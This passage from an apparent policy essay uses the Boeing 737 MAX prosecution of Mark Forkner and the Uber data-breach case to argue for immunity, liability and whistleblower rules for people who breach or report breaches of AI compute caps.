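Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Part of Mark Forkner's job as Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX was to tell the FAA what pilots needed to know, and the FAA left MCAS out of its training requirements. In 2016, after discovering in a simulator that MCAS operated at lower speeds than he had thought, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

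Boeing settled with the Justice Department in January 2021 for $2.5 billion. The agreement attributed the misconduct to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not been involved. A grand jury indicted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, that October. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of the four remaining fraud counts. Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing.

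The verdict suggests that a jury can refuse to convict a mid-level employee when the people who designed and approved a system are not on trial. It does not prove that Forkner was a scapegoat, since jurors did not have to give reasons. The trial would still alarm an engineer at an AI developer, because the most damaging evidence against Forkner was a candid message about a mistake he had just discovered, which a more careful employee would not have sent.

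The Uber case raised the same problem further up the company. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, knew about the payment to the hackers, and the judge who sentenced Sullivan asked why prosecutors had not charged Kalanick too. Uber itself received a non-prosecution agreement. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team who had worked on the hackers' agreements, testified against Sullivan under immunity, but his testimony did not lead to charges against anyone more senior.

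A compliance officer at an AI developer could be even more exposed to prosecution. Suppose the law made her responsible for the compute ledger but the company gave her no power to stop a run. If executives ignored her emails, prosecutors would still find her signature more easily than anyone else's.

### Rules that could keep people talking

Legislators could give immunity to anyone who reported an accidental breach within, say, 72 hours of discovering it, if they also stopped the run that caused it and preserved the records. Someone who broke a rule by mistake could then report it without fear of prosecution. They would lose the protection if they read an engineer's warning about the breach and let the run finish.

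Immunity for people who broke the cap deliberately would need stricter conditions, because otherwise they could plan the breach and the confession together. As in antitrust, it could go only to the first person to confess, and never to the person who ordered the run. The regulator should still delete the model and recover any profit, so that nobody gains by confessing late.

A separate rule could stop prosecutors from using an incident report against the person who wrote it, while letting them rely on evidence from elsewhere. But the rule could ruin a good case. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Investigators would therefore have to keep AI incident reports away from the prosecution team, much as NASA, rather than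 the FAA, collects pilots' safety reports.

To limit scapegoating, the law could place the main duty on whoever controls the money and the chips, because that person can stop a run without asking permission and a compliance officer often can't. The budget holder would have to answer a compliance officer's written objection in writing before the run continued. Putting a warning on record would then make the officer safer, whereas the SolarWinds case discouraged officers from recording warnings.

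Engineers also need to be able to refuse illegal work. American nuclear workers are already legally protected if they refuse to do something that breaks nuclear safety law, as long as they have told their employer why it is illegal. A similar rule for AI would have to cover shares as well as wages. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An engineer who refused to secretly start an illegal run could not count on press coverage, so the law should protect the shares she would have earned by obeying.
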